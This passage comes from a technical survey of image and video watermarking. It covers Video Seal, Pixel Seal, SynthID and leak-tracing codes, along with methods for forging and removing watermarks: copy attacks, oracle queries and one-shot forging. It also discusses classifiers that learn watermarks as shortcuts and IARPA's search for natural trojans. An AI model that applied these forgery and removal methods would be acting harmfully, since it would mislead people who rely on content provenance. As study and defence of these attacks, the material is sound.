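If every frame carries the same message, losing one removes only a little of the evidence for it. A message spread across frames can be longer and can reveal where someone has cut the video, but the decoder must identify which part of the message it is reading.

A decoder that relies on frame numbers can fail when a video's frame rate changes. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) compares two decoders on the same three clips. After conversion from 30 to 24 frames a second, the decoder that relied on frame numbers did no better than guessing, while a run-length decoder, which does not need them, read nearly every bit. The run-length decoder also read at least 99.4% of the bits in each clip in a harder test, in which a screen recorder captured the video as it played. These recordings had 255 frames for every 240 played and were about 35 frames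 out of alignment. Three clips are too few to establish how often the method would fail.

VideoShield marks a video generator's starting noise, much as Tree-Ring does for images, and adds template bits that let the decoder work out where frames belong after someone has inserted, deleted or swapped some. VideoMark also marks the starting noise, and uses edit distance to find the alignment with the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions (*Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking*, 2026). It can carry 512 bits per frame, but *VideoMark* (2025) reports that strong blur, resizing and H.264 compression weaken it at that payload. Both systems can mark only videos that their own generator makes. Reading VideoShield's mark also requires running the generator backwards, which took about 11 seconds per video in Jiang and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.05 seconds for Video Seal.

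Cropping and rotation cause the same problem within a frame. *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (Fernandez, Souček and colleagues, 2025) describes SyncSeal, which adds a second invisible signal to an image. Its decoder estimates how the image was cropped or rotated, so that a program can undo the change before reading the main watermark.

### Video Seal and its successors

Meta released Video Seal in December 2024 with its code and trained weights. The original version carries 96 bits. To save time, it shrinks a frame to 256 by 256 pixels, computes the mark at that size, enlarges it and adds it to the full-size frame. It does this for every fourth frame and copies the mark to the next three. Leaving those three unmarked would cause flicker and weaken the evidence that the video is marked, while copying the mark to more frames would leave ghost-like traces behind moving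 objects.

On a server's CPUs (ordinary processors), embedding a watermark took 1.14 seconds per second of video, slightly slower than real time, and reading it took 0.69 seconds. On a graphics processor (GPU), embedding took 0.42 seconds and reading took 0.11. These times exclude loading and saving the video. In deployment, Meta got the whole process on CPUs to within 5% of the GPU's speed, partly because its GPUs could not compress video and had to send every frame back to be compressed.

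Compression strongly affects how accurately a watermark can be read. Codecs have a quality setting called the constant rate factor (CRF). Higher values compress the video more, and 23 is a common default for H.264. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests with H.264, Video Seal read 97% of bits correctly at CRF 30, 89% at CRF 40 and 72% at CRF 50, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower with H.265, at 76% for CRF 40 and 54% for CRF 50. With H.264 at CRF 40, accuracy was 72% when the video was also cropped to half its area and darkened.

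Version 1.0 raised the payload to 256 bits. Pixel Seal, described by Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) in *Pixel Seal*, has the same payload but a different way of hiding the mark. Its training drops the usual formulas for visible difference and relies on a network that tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. For video, it shares part of the calculation among four neighbouring frames but still adjusts the mark to each one, which makes embedding up to 2.2 times as fast as marking every frame separately. Souček and colleagues compared the versions on three-second extracts from 96 videos, averaging over several strengths of each edit:

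| System | Payload in bits | Bits correct after compression | After geometric changes | After compression, crop and brightness change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal, original | 96 | 81% | 83% | 64% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 87% | 87% | 59% |
| Pixel Seal | 256 | 86% | 98% | 68% |

Pixel Seal's advantage is in surviving geometric changes such as crops and rotations. It is no better than version 1.0 at surviving compression alone. ChunkySeal, a larger related model, embeds 1,024 bits.

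At 68% accuracy, a decoder can't recover a 256-bit serial number without very heavy error correction. It can still detect the mark if it knows which message to expect. If unmarked videos produced bits like fair coin tosses, fewer than one in 100 million would match the expected message that well. Souček and colleagues use this calculation to argue that careful calibration on unmarked material is unnecessary. However, the bits from real decoders usually don't behave like fair coin tosses, so the figure is only a rough guide.

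### Benchmarks from outside Meta

Cao and colleagues tested five systems on 500 generated clips at 12 codec settings. On average, COVER read 93.7% of bits correctly, VideoShield 91.0% and Video Seal 67.1%. With H.264 compression at CRF 35, Video Seal read 62% correctly, while its developers reported 89% at the stronger compression of CRF 40. Much of this gap is probably due to the clips. Cao and colleagues used 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, whereas the developers used several seconds of video at its original resolution, which gives the decoder more frames and pixels to average over.

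COVER's lead is also less useful than it looks, because its watermark carries only eight bits. A decoder that requires all eight to match wrongly identifies 0.39% of unmarked videos as marked, and it detected only 71% of COVER's marked videos. VideoShield's detection rate was 97%. Cao and colleagues did not test cropping or deliberate removal.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, judged Pixel Seal the best balance of quality, robustness, speed and cost for video among openly licensed systems. Their video test used six 2.5-second clips and covered compression, downscaling and cropping, but not dropped or re-timed frames. Six clips are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. By their calculation, showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,688 independent unmarked items with no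 false alarms. They also found that the same compressed file could yield different watermark bits on two types of processor, because the computers converted its colours differently.

### Marks that trace leaks

To find out who leaked a film, a studio needs a different watermark in every copy. In cinemas, the projection equipment adds a watermark during the showing, and this mark has to remain readable in a camcorder recording of the screen. The Digital Cinema Initiatives specification, written by the major Hollywood studios, calls for 35 bits in every five minutes of film, enough to identify the place and approximate time of the showing.

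Many streaming services prepare two versions of every short segment, A and B, with different invisible marks, and send each subscriber a unique sequence of As and Bs. They do this because marking a separate copy for each of a million viewers would be too expensive. Twenty segments allow 2²⁰ sequences, just over a million. With six-second segments, two minutes of a leaked stream can identify the account, if the decoder reads every segment correctly. The service has to store twice as much video, but it does no watermarking during viewing.

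Two subscribers can try to defeat this by mixing segments from their copies. If the sequences are random, the two copies agree on about half of the segments, so the pirated copy matches both subscribers there. In the other half, each segment matches one of them. Over 144 segments, or about 14 minutes, at least one of the two will typically match the pirated copy in 108 or more, while an innocent subscriber matches about 72. The chance that any of a million innocent subscribers reaches 108 is below one in a thousand. Larger groups are harder to catch, and in the best-known codes for this purpose, which Gábor Tardos introduced in 2003, the number of segments needed grows with the square of the number of pirates.

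## Forging and removing watermarks

A watermark detector is a model built to respond to a hidden pattern. Anyone who can reproduce the pattern can add it to any picture and cause a false detection. An attacker can also weaken the pattern in a watermarked picture enough that the detector misses it.

### Copying a mark from one picture to another

The classic forgery is the copy attack, which Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel described in *Watermark copy attack* (2000). The attacker uses a filter to estimate the watermark in a marked picture, much as a noise filter separates grain from a photograph. The attacker then adapts the estimate to a second picture and adds it. The attacker needs neither the key nor knowledge of how the watermark works. Kutter and colleagues tried the attack on commercial and non-commercial schemes and found it very effective.

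The earlier spread-spectrum example shows why a rough estimate of the pattern is enough to forge a watermark. The owner added a pattern of 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1, at strength 1, and the detector's threshold was 0.5. Suppose the filter removes most of the picture but leaves random detail with a standard deviation of 3 on top of the mark. If the attacker guesses each entry from the sign of what is left, 63% of the guesses are right and 37% are wrong. Adding the guessed pattern to a new picture at strength 3 raises the detector's average by 3 × (0.63 − 0.37), or about 0.78. The average then exceeds the threshold more than 99% of the time.

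An attacker who has many pictures with the same pattern can average them to estimate the pattern better, as with video frames. Learned encoders can fit the mark to each picture, which should make this attack harder, but their training usually doesn't enforce this, and many produce nearly the same pattern every time.

### Estimating a learned mark

Some attackers use pairs of pictures, one marked and one unmarked. *MetaSeal*, a 2025 paper on defending against forgery, describes the simplest version, which averages the difference between the marked and unmarked pictures over many pairs and adds the result to a new picture. Outsiders rarely have such pairs. Later attacks needed only marked pictures, but they needed thousands or tens of thousands with the same payload, which are hard to collect when a system changes the payload with the date or the user.

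Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, reduced the number of marked pictures a forger needs to one. They trained a network, without using any real watermarks, to rate ordinary photographs above copies with artificial waves, lines or noise added. A program then adjusts the marked picture until the network rates it as cleaner, and treats what it removed as an estimate of the watermark. The method works like the copy attack, but replaces the filter with the network's learned rating of how natural a picture looks.

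The team tested the method on four learned watermarks, including TrustMark and Video Seal, and reported that it can forge even some watermarks that adapt to the image. Most of the team's members work at Meta, which makes Video Seal, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

Marks written during generation can be forged in a different way. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a 2025 survey, describes an attack that recovers the starting noise of one marked picture and generates a new picture from it. The new picture also carries the mark, because the mark is in the noise rather than in what the picture shows. *CSGuard* (2026) counters this by tying the process to a secret matrix. Its decoder read 96% of the bits correctly in genuine pictures and 70% in forged ones, so a threshold can separate most of them, but 28% of the forgeries still succeeded.

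A more general defence is to make the mark depend on the picture's content. Engineers at the watermarking company Digimarc proposed this in 2003, and *MetaSeal* adds cryptography. In principle, the payload contains a signed summary of the picture, so a mark copied to another picture does not match it. It is hard to find a summary that stays the same when someone compresses or crops the picture but changes when someone substitutes a different one.

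### The parallel with attacks on classifiers

Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, a paper later retitled *Forgotten Siblings*, pointed out that watermarking and machine-learning researchers had developed much the same attacks without noticing each other's work. A watermark detector is a classifier with two labels, "marked" and "unmarked". In both fields, the attacker solves the same problem:

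minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y

Here x is the picture, t is the change the attacker makes, d(t) is the size of that change, f is the model's output and y is the output the attacker wants. If y is "bus", the attack produces an adversarial example. If y is "unmarked", it is a removal attack, and if y is "marked", it is a forgery.

An attacker who can query the detector can forge or remove a watermark by trial and error, which is called an oracle attack. A detector that returns a score is easier to attack than one that answers only yes or no, because the score shows whether each small change helped. With a yes-or-no detector, the attacker learns most from images close to the threshold, where a tiny change can flip the result.

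Repeated queries can also reveal the pattern itself. In the spread-spectrum example, an attacker with a picture right at the threshold could change one coefficient at a time and learn one entry of the pattern from each detector output, so about 10,000 queries would reveal all of it. Quiring and colleagues compare this to model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a classifier from its outputs. An attacker who has the pattern can remove it cleanly or add it to any picture. Neural decoders don't compute a simple sum, so neither this method nor the query count carries over directly to them.

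Defences also transfer between watermarking and machine learning. Quiring and colleagues took a watermarking defence that tracks earlier queries and used it to make decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, harder to extract. They also blocked oracle attacks on watermarks with a machine-learning technique that combines different classifiers.

Query limits became more important on 7 October 2026, when Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone. According to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026), the free website checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) reports that Google bars bulk queries and deletes each upload once it returns the result, but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. A defence that tracks queries needs some record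 of this kind, though Google may keep the signature for another purpose.

### SynthID's threat models

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In their threat model for SynthID-Image, Gowal and colleagues consider four main attacks, along with attempts to alter the payload.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What helps the attacker | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, or evasion | A marked picture that the decoder misses | Answers from the decoder, a similar model to practise on, or a generator that can redraw the picture | Training on altered and adversarial pictures, query limits |
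| Forgery | An unmarked picture that the decoder flags | Marked pictures, especially with their originals, or answers from the decoder | Marks tied to the content, a check against stored fingerprints |
| Secret extraction | A hidden key, such as one used to encode payloads | Marked pictures to analyse, or inside access | Varied marks, tight control of keys |
| Model extraction | A copy of the encoder or decoder, or details of its design | Many inputs with their outputs | Marks that are hard to imitate, query limits, restricted access |

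Pairs of original and marked pictures are particularly useful against a system that marks finished pictures, because subtracting one from the other leaves the mark. Google can keep such pairs private as long as it runs the encoder only on its own generators' output. A company that uses SynthID as a service can make as many pairs as it likes, and anyone could do the same if Google published the encoder. Publishing one version of the encoder could also weaken the others, because attackers could practise on it.

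If the encoder marked an image differently each time it was generated from the same prompt and starting noise, an attacker could compare the copies and isolate the marks. Gowal and colleagues therefore want identical requests to produce identical output. They also want similar but not identical pictures to carry different marks, because an attacker can sometimes guess what a simple or memorised picture looked like before marking. In the extreme case of a plain blue square, subtracting the blue leaves only the watermark. The encoder can leave such pictures unmarked.

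To guard against copying, the training penalises marks that still work when someone transfers them to another picture. Google has also explored storing a fingerprint of each generated picture and accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. This check would reject a forged mark on a photograph. But storage costs money, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so Google would have to delete fingerprints after a while. The check could then no longer distinguish a forged mark from a genuine one whose fingerprint had been deleted.

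Gowal and colleagues mainly aim to make attacks from outside too resource-intensive to carry out at scale. They do not expect to stop a determined attacker who has the models. Their goal is sensible against someone who wants to strip marks from a million pictures, but it gives less protection to a single important photograph, because a forger can spend days of computing on it.

### How well removal works

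Published success rates for removing watermarks vary widely. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, a study from May 2026, examined six attacks. One removed the watermark from 2 of 186 pictures (1.1%), while another succeeded on 334 of 500 (66.8%). Both attacks have a generative model redraw the picture, so the type of attack is a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

The same study trained forensic detectors to recognise pictures that had been through each attack, and the detectors caught the weak attack as well as the strong one. Removing a watermark may therefore leave another detectable pattern in the picture. This helps platforms look for known attacks, but a detector trained on those may miss a new one. Ordinary AI enhancement tools might also leave similar traces in pictures that never had a watermark.

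*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that a second watermark can erase the first. The experiments covered 48 combinations of attacking and victim watermarks on two sets of images. Adding a watermark and removing one are nearly the same problem, since both require a small, invisible change that controls the decoder's output. An attacker can therefore remove a watermark with a suitable encoder alone. If two people claim the same picture, whoever marked it last can plausibly pass as its author, because the original mark is missing or weaker than the new one.

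In *Erasing the Invisible*, a 2024 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, attackers who knew the watermarking method but not its key removed watermarks more effectively than those who knew neither. Keeping the method secret therefore gives a company some protection until someone identifies the method.

There is little direct evidence on SynthID. *MarkNull* (2026) tested several removal attacks on just 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator, so each picture shifts the success rate by five percentage points. SynthID-Image withstood one attack but failed badly against stronger ones. This is consistent with Gowal and colleagues' own account, which reports robustness to weak, off-the-shelf models that redraw a picture. *MarkNull* attributes the failures to adding the mark after generation, but *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* reports overwriting marks added during generation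 as well.

The study also had to rely on Google's Gemini chatbot to check whether each mark was still there, because the decoder was not public. Gemini's answers have been unreliable. The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers about the same doctored image from the White House. In one attempt, Gemini did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. *Warning*, Schenk's (2026) analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that Gemini appeared to mix up results within a chat and consistently gave false positives and false negatives under certain conditions. Some of the apparent removals could therefore be Gemini's mistakes, though such mistakes are unlikely to explain a clear difference between attacks.

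### When people treat a mark as proof

In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, which showed it was AI-generated, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). People learn to trust watermarks from cases like this, which makes a forged watermark more valuable.

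A positive result from a watermark detector is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose half of all AI-generated pictures carry a mark the detector can read, and the detector finds 98% of those marks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. A positive result is then about 490 times as likely for an AI-generated picture as for a real photograph, so it multiplies the odds that the picture is AI-generated by about 490. A negative result only cuts those odds by about half, because half of AI-generated pictures have no readable mark.

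Removing a watermark does harm comparable to forging one only if people treat a missing mark as proof that a picture is genuine. A careful viewer who finds no mark is about as uncertain as before the test, but a forged mark gives that viewer strong evidence for something false. Someone embarrassed by a genuine photograph, or accused of a crime because of it, could add an AI company's mark and point to the detector's result as evidence that the picture is fake. Journalists would then have to prove that the picture is real, perhaps by finding the original file or another photograph of the same event.

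A forged watermark can make a fake photograph look real, because some press agencies and camera makers use watermarks to show that a photograph is authentic. A forger can also put a company's mark on an incriminating picture so that the company appears to have produced it.

Someone can discredit a real photograph without forging anything. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact notes in *Story about struggling nurse posted on MP’s social media accounts is ‘fictional’* that a SynthID mark cannot show whether AI made the whole picture or someone used an AI tool to brighten a real one. A trivial edit can therefore add a genuine mark to a real photograph. Defences against forgery do not help, because Google's own encoder added the mark. In the nurse's case, Full Fact also relied on other clues, such as blurry text on the wheelie bins and a front door with odd proportions.

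### False alarms without an attacker

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the level in Gowal and colleagues' benchmark, wrongly flags about 1,000 of every million unmarked pictures. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many marked pictures are in the same collection. If a collection has a million unmarked pictures and 100,000 marked ones, and the detector finds 98% of the marked ones, it raises 98,000 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of the flags are wrong. If there are only 1,000 marked pictures, it raises 980 correct flags, and slightly more than half of all flags are wrong.

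A newspaper's photo archive is closer to the second case than a feed full of AI art is. A stricter threshold with a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about one false alarm instead of 1,000, but the detector would also miss more real marks. Errors can also be systematic. If one phone's image processing happens to produce a pattern that resembles the mark, the detector could flag many pictures from that phone.

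Full Fact (2026) investigated Google's tool two weeks after its public launch. The tool had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Full Fact describes apparent false positives, not an attack. Five images can't establish a false positive rate without a count of the images checked, and a politician may not know that an assistant or a phone app used AI to retouch a picture. But the politicians had to deny the result publicly, just as they would have if someone had forged the watermarks.

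## Watermarks that models learn to respond to by accident

An image classifier can learn by accident to respond to a watermark, as in the earlier example of a picture agency whose mark appeared mostly on buses. Researchers have documented this for pictures of horses, cardboard boxes and green apples. In all three cases the marks were visible, such as a copyright line or a stock agency's logo.

### Why training rewards a shortcut

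Suppose the training set has 1,000 bus and 1,000 truck photographs, and the agency's visible watermark appears on 200 of the bus photographs and 2 of the truck photographs. A marked photograph is then 100 times as likely to show a bus as a truck, so a classifier that responds to the mark makes fewer errors in training than one that ignores it. The mark is also easy to learn because it looks the same every time, while buses vary in colour, angle and distance.

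If training gives the mark exactly the weight that these counts justify, adding it to a picture multiplies the odds of "bus" by 100. If a truck is half hidden and its visible part makes "truck" 20 times as likely as "bus", adding the mark makes "bus" five times as likely as "truck", and the label changes. If the truck is in plain view and the odds favor "truck" by 1,000 to 1, the mark reduces them to 10 to 1, and the label stays the same. A mark learned by accident therefore tends to change the labels of some pictures but not others.

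Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) defines it as a feature that predicts the label in training but not when conditions change after deployment. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

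Ordinary testing often misses a shortcut because developers usually set aside part of the same collection for testing. The mark then appears on the test buses too and raises the score. If every bus carried the mark and no truck did, no test on the same data could show whether the label referred to the vehicle or the mark. Someone would have to add outside information, for example by removing the mark from some pictures and checking whether the model's answers change.

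A strong enough shortcut can keep a model from learning the real features. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) deliberately put a different visible number on the training pictures of each class. Accuracy on unmarked pictures stayed below 30%, compared with more than 50% when the training pictures had no numbers.

### Horses and the source tag

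PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A program collected the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and many of the horse pictures carried a copyright mark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on this benchmark. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the picture and computes a weighted sum. The other was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They were almost equally good at ranking horse pictures above the rest, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%.

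The team then calculated how much each pixel contributed to the "horse" score. In the neural network, the largest contributions came from the horse and rider, but in the Fisher vector classifier they came from the lower left corner, where about one fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag. When the team cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse". When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network.

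These demonstrations show that the tag could flip an answer, but a few chosen pictures can't establish how often it would. They also don't show that neural networks are immune. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models partly to the neural network's earlier training on ImageNet, which has related classes such as zebras. They also attribute it partly to the older model's design, which treats regions of the picture separately and so makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to use.

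The neural network also used a shortcut. It partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that the developers had added to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. The team missed this when inspecting individual pictures, but found it with a program that grouped pictures by which pixels had contributed to the answer. For horses in the Fisher vector classifier, the same program found four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide ones. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

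### Cartons and Chinese characters

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including "carton". Many of the carton training pictures have Chinese text across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers used this text to recognise cartons. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the text, and the standard network ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

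To measure the effect, the team put semi-transparent Chinese text in the centre of every validation picture. They used the word for "shortcut" instead of a factory's name, because the models responded to such marks even when the wording differed. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the models (10.6 in a 2022 version of the study), but it rose for pictures of cartons. The table shows some of the models. The ViT models are transformers, a newer type of network, and CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions.

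| Model | Accuracy without the mark | Change with the mark, all classes | Change with the mark, cartons only | Rise in the average probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points | 7.56 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 | 1.20 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | 0.82 |
| CLIP, trained on OpenAI's data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | 0.03 |

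The last column matters most to an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. This mark is fairly effective at causing errors, but not at producing a specific one. In ResNet-50, it raised the average probability of "carton" about a hundredfold, but only to 7.6%. In CLIP, that probability barely changed, so almost none of the new errors can have been "carton". They may have occurred because the text hid part of the object or resembled something in another class.

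Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested whether other classes responded too. They made four marked copies of each of 998 ImageNet pictures, one each in Chinese, Latin and Hindi script and one in digits. Each mark was seven random characters at a random place. They then ran all the pictures through 20 networks trained on ImageNet.

They measured how well each class's score separated marked from unmarked pictures. The measure, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen marked picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A value of 0.5 means the mark makes no difference, 1 that it always raises the score, and 0 that it always lowers it. Nearly all the networks had classes highly sensitive to Chinese characters, and GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 out of 1,000. Across the 20 networks, the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe",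 which have no obvious link to Chinese text. The other scripts had much weaker effects, mostly on classes where writing belongs, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

An attacker can't necessarily make the model output a sensitive class. The score for "broom" could rise on every marked picture, giving an AUC of 1, and still never exceed the score for the right answer. An attacker could try the 285 sensitive classes, but probably far fewer would give a working trigger.

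### Green apples and a stock agency

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found the third case while searching for the smallest realistic change to a picture that would change a classifier's answer. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* describes how their program altered pictures until the classifier labelled them "granny smith", the green apple, and kept adding shapes that looked like text. The team then checked the 1,300 training pictures of that class and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the stock agency iStockphoto.

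They tested the explanation by adding an imitation iStockphoto watermark to the test pictures. Precision is the share of pictures labelled "granny smith" that really show one, and recall is the share of granny smith pictures that get the label.

| Model | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, granny smith | Recall, granny smith | Other pictures labelled "granny smith" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% | 3 → 22 |
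| ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% | 14 → 27 |
| EfficientNet-B7 (Noisy Student) | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% | 3 → 13 |

The last column assumes that the test set had 30 granny smith pictures, which fits the percentages. If the other 999 classes were about the same size, the watermark made ResNet-50 label 19 more of nearly 30,000 pictures as granny smiths. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but it was enough to make almost half of the "granny smith" answers wrong. The watermark probably changes the answer only when the object already resembles an apple, like the bell pepper that Boreiko and colleagues give as an example.

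The model assigned most of the newly misclassified images to other classes. The iStockphoto mark contains thin lines, which Boreiko and colleagues say are typical of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". They also suggest that JFT-300M, a private Google collection used to train the EfficientNet model, contains similar watermarked apples. That is possible, but the model also learned from ImageNet's labelled pictures, which could explain the effect on their own.

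An invisible watermark could become a shortcut in the same way. Suppose a developer has too few bus pictures and adds more from one image generator that watermarks everything it makes. The watermark would then be more common on buses than on trucks. This is an inference from how training works, and an invisible mark is weaker than a printed logo and might not survive the resizing that pictures go through before training. But models can learn small patterns. In another of Evtimov and colleagues' deliberate tests, changing an average of 22 of the 3,072 values in each small training picture nearly halved accuracy on unaltered pictures.

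### Why fine-tuned models inherit the weakness

Many developers start with a network already trained on ImageNet. They keep most of its layers fixed and train only a new last layer on their own pictures, which is one form of fine-tuning. The fixed layers turn each picture into a list of numbers called features, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each label.

A feature that responds to Chinese characters in the original network still does so in the new one. Suppose the developer's own pictures contain no such characters, so the feature stays between 0 and 0.3 throughout training. Its weight then has little effect on the error, and training does little to reduce it to zero. If a marked picture later raises the feature to 6, a remaining weight of 0.5 adds 3 to one label's score, which may be enough to make that score the highest. The developer can't find this problem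 by checking the new training data, because the mark was never in it. But an attacker can download the original network and look for marks to try on models built from it.

Bykov and colleagues tested a simple remedy on DenseNet-161, which produces 2,208 features. They ranked the features by their sensitivity to Chinese characters, discarded the most sensitive ones and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a collection of images of 256 kinds of object. Discarding 0.5% of the features, about 11, greatly reduced how strongly the new classes responded to the characters. Discarding up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the developer has to know which mark to test for, and removing features that respond to Chinese characters may not reduce the model's response to a stock agency's logo.

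Li and colleagues added the watermark at random to training pictures of all classes, so that it no longer predicted "carton". This cut the loss of accuracy from 25.4 points to 5.8 in a ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer. They warn that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. For example, training on pictures with altered textures increased the mark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36, but that is a difference of only three pictures, because the validation set had 50 pictures of cartons. Their artificial car pictures, which had two built-in shortcuts, are better evidence. Three of the four methods that suppressed reliance on the background more than doubled the loss of accuracy when the other shortcut, an object beside the car, was misleading.

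### Models that learned from captions

Using a larger training set does not reliably eliminate such marks. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton pictures in LAION, a set of up to two billion captioned web pictures that developers have used to train versions of CLIP. This probably explains why CLIP recognised cartons better when the mark was present, even though it was not trained on ImageNet's labels.

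Models trained on captions can also respond to the meaning of a watermark's text. In *SwordBench* (2026), researchers put text watermarks on pictures from ten classes, including "tractor", "pizza" and "church". Misleading text lowered the accuracy of CLIP and of SigLIP, a similar model from Google, but had no effect on DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures alone. The researchers suggest that learning from captions teaches a model to treat writing in a picture as a clue to its content. They had also added matching watermarks during the last stage of training to make the models more sensitive, so the results don't show how large the effect would be by accident. The comparison with DINOv2 is still informative because the added watermarks did not make that model sensitive.

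If a model responds to the meaning of a mark, an attacker can write the wrong answer on the picture without knowing which logo was common in the training data. *MiMu* (2025), a study of shortcuts in transformers, reports that a watermark's meaning, style and position all affect how strongly a model relies on it. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP or SigLIP to process the picture, so they could inherit this sensitivity much as fine-tuned classifiers do.

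### IARPA's search for natural trojans

IARPA's programme encountered accidental weaknesses as a possible cause of false alarms. Its teams built software to detect planted backdoors, and a clean model with a strong shortcut might look as if someone had tampered with it. Reese and colleagues mostly call these weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone intended them.

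The evaluators began with the false alarms, treating a clean model as a candidate if half or fewer of the teams' best detectors had classified it correctly. In nine of the 12 rounds they examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models met this condition, including 36 of 252 in Round 5. They then compared the candidates' settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. Candidates had often received more adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make a model resist them. In some rounds, many candidates also shared a training dataset. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms. The evaluators acknowledge that being hard to classify does not prove that a model has a weakness.

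In a second experiment, the evaluators looked directly for weaknesses in models that recognised traffic signs. They used a program to search for a patch that would consistently make each model produce the wrong label, and compared clean models with models that had planted backdoors. The small patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted triggers.

Some patches worked on clean models, but the small ones were much less reliable than the planted triggers, which the programme had designed to succeed almost every time. The backdoored models had a few more very successful patches than the clean ones, but many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger, and without them the two groups looked alike. The content of the patch mattered too. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that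 natural vulnerabilities are real but weaker than planted triggers, and did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Its traffic-sign models came from Round 11, in which only one of the 108 clean models was a candidate, so it provides little evidence about whether the candidates in other rounds had natural trojans. The program also computed its patches to fool each model, while the source tag and the iStockphoto mark got their effect from the training data, so the results are better evidence about computed patches than about learned watermarks.

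The third experiment used a classifier for satellite pictures that was right 67% of the time. The evaluators sorted the pictures of each class by properties that should not affect the label, such as cloud cover, month, hour and map zone, and compared the error rates. For a group of n pictures with error rate p and another of n′ pictures with error rate p′, they computed

z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

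where p\* is the error rate of both groups together. If the property made no difference, z would rarely be beyond 2 or −2. For "military facility", it was −14.3 when they compared pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with the rest.

The evaluators picked the time window with the most extreme value, which exaggerates the result, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce −14.3 if the pictures were independent. That value doesn't measure the size of the effect, which also depends on the number of pictures. With an overall error rate of 30%, it would mean a gap of 29 percentage points if each group had 1,000 pictures, but only 9 points if each had 10,000. An adversary also can't move a base to another map zone. Reese and colleagues give a more practical hypothetical example, in which a model has learned to associate football pitches with schools and an adversary could build a pitch on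 a military site.

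## Watermark patterns that fool a model nobody has tampered with

A mark that a model learned by accident rarely produces the wrong answer an attacker wants. An attacker gets more control by computing a mark for a specific model, which works even when the training data were clean and the model passes every ordinary test.

### How tiny changes add up to a different answer

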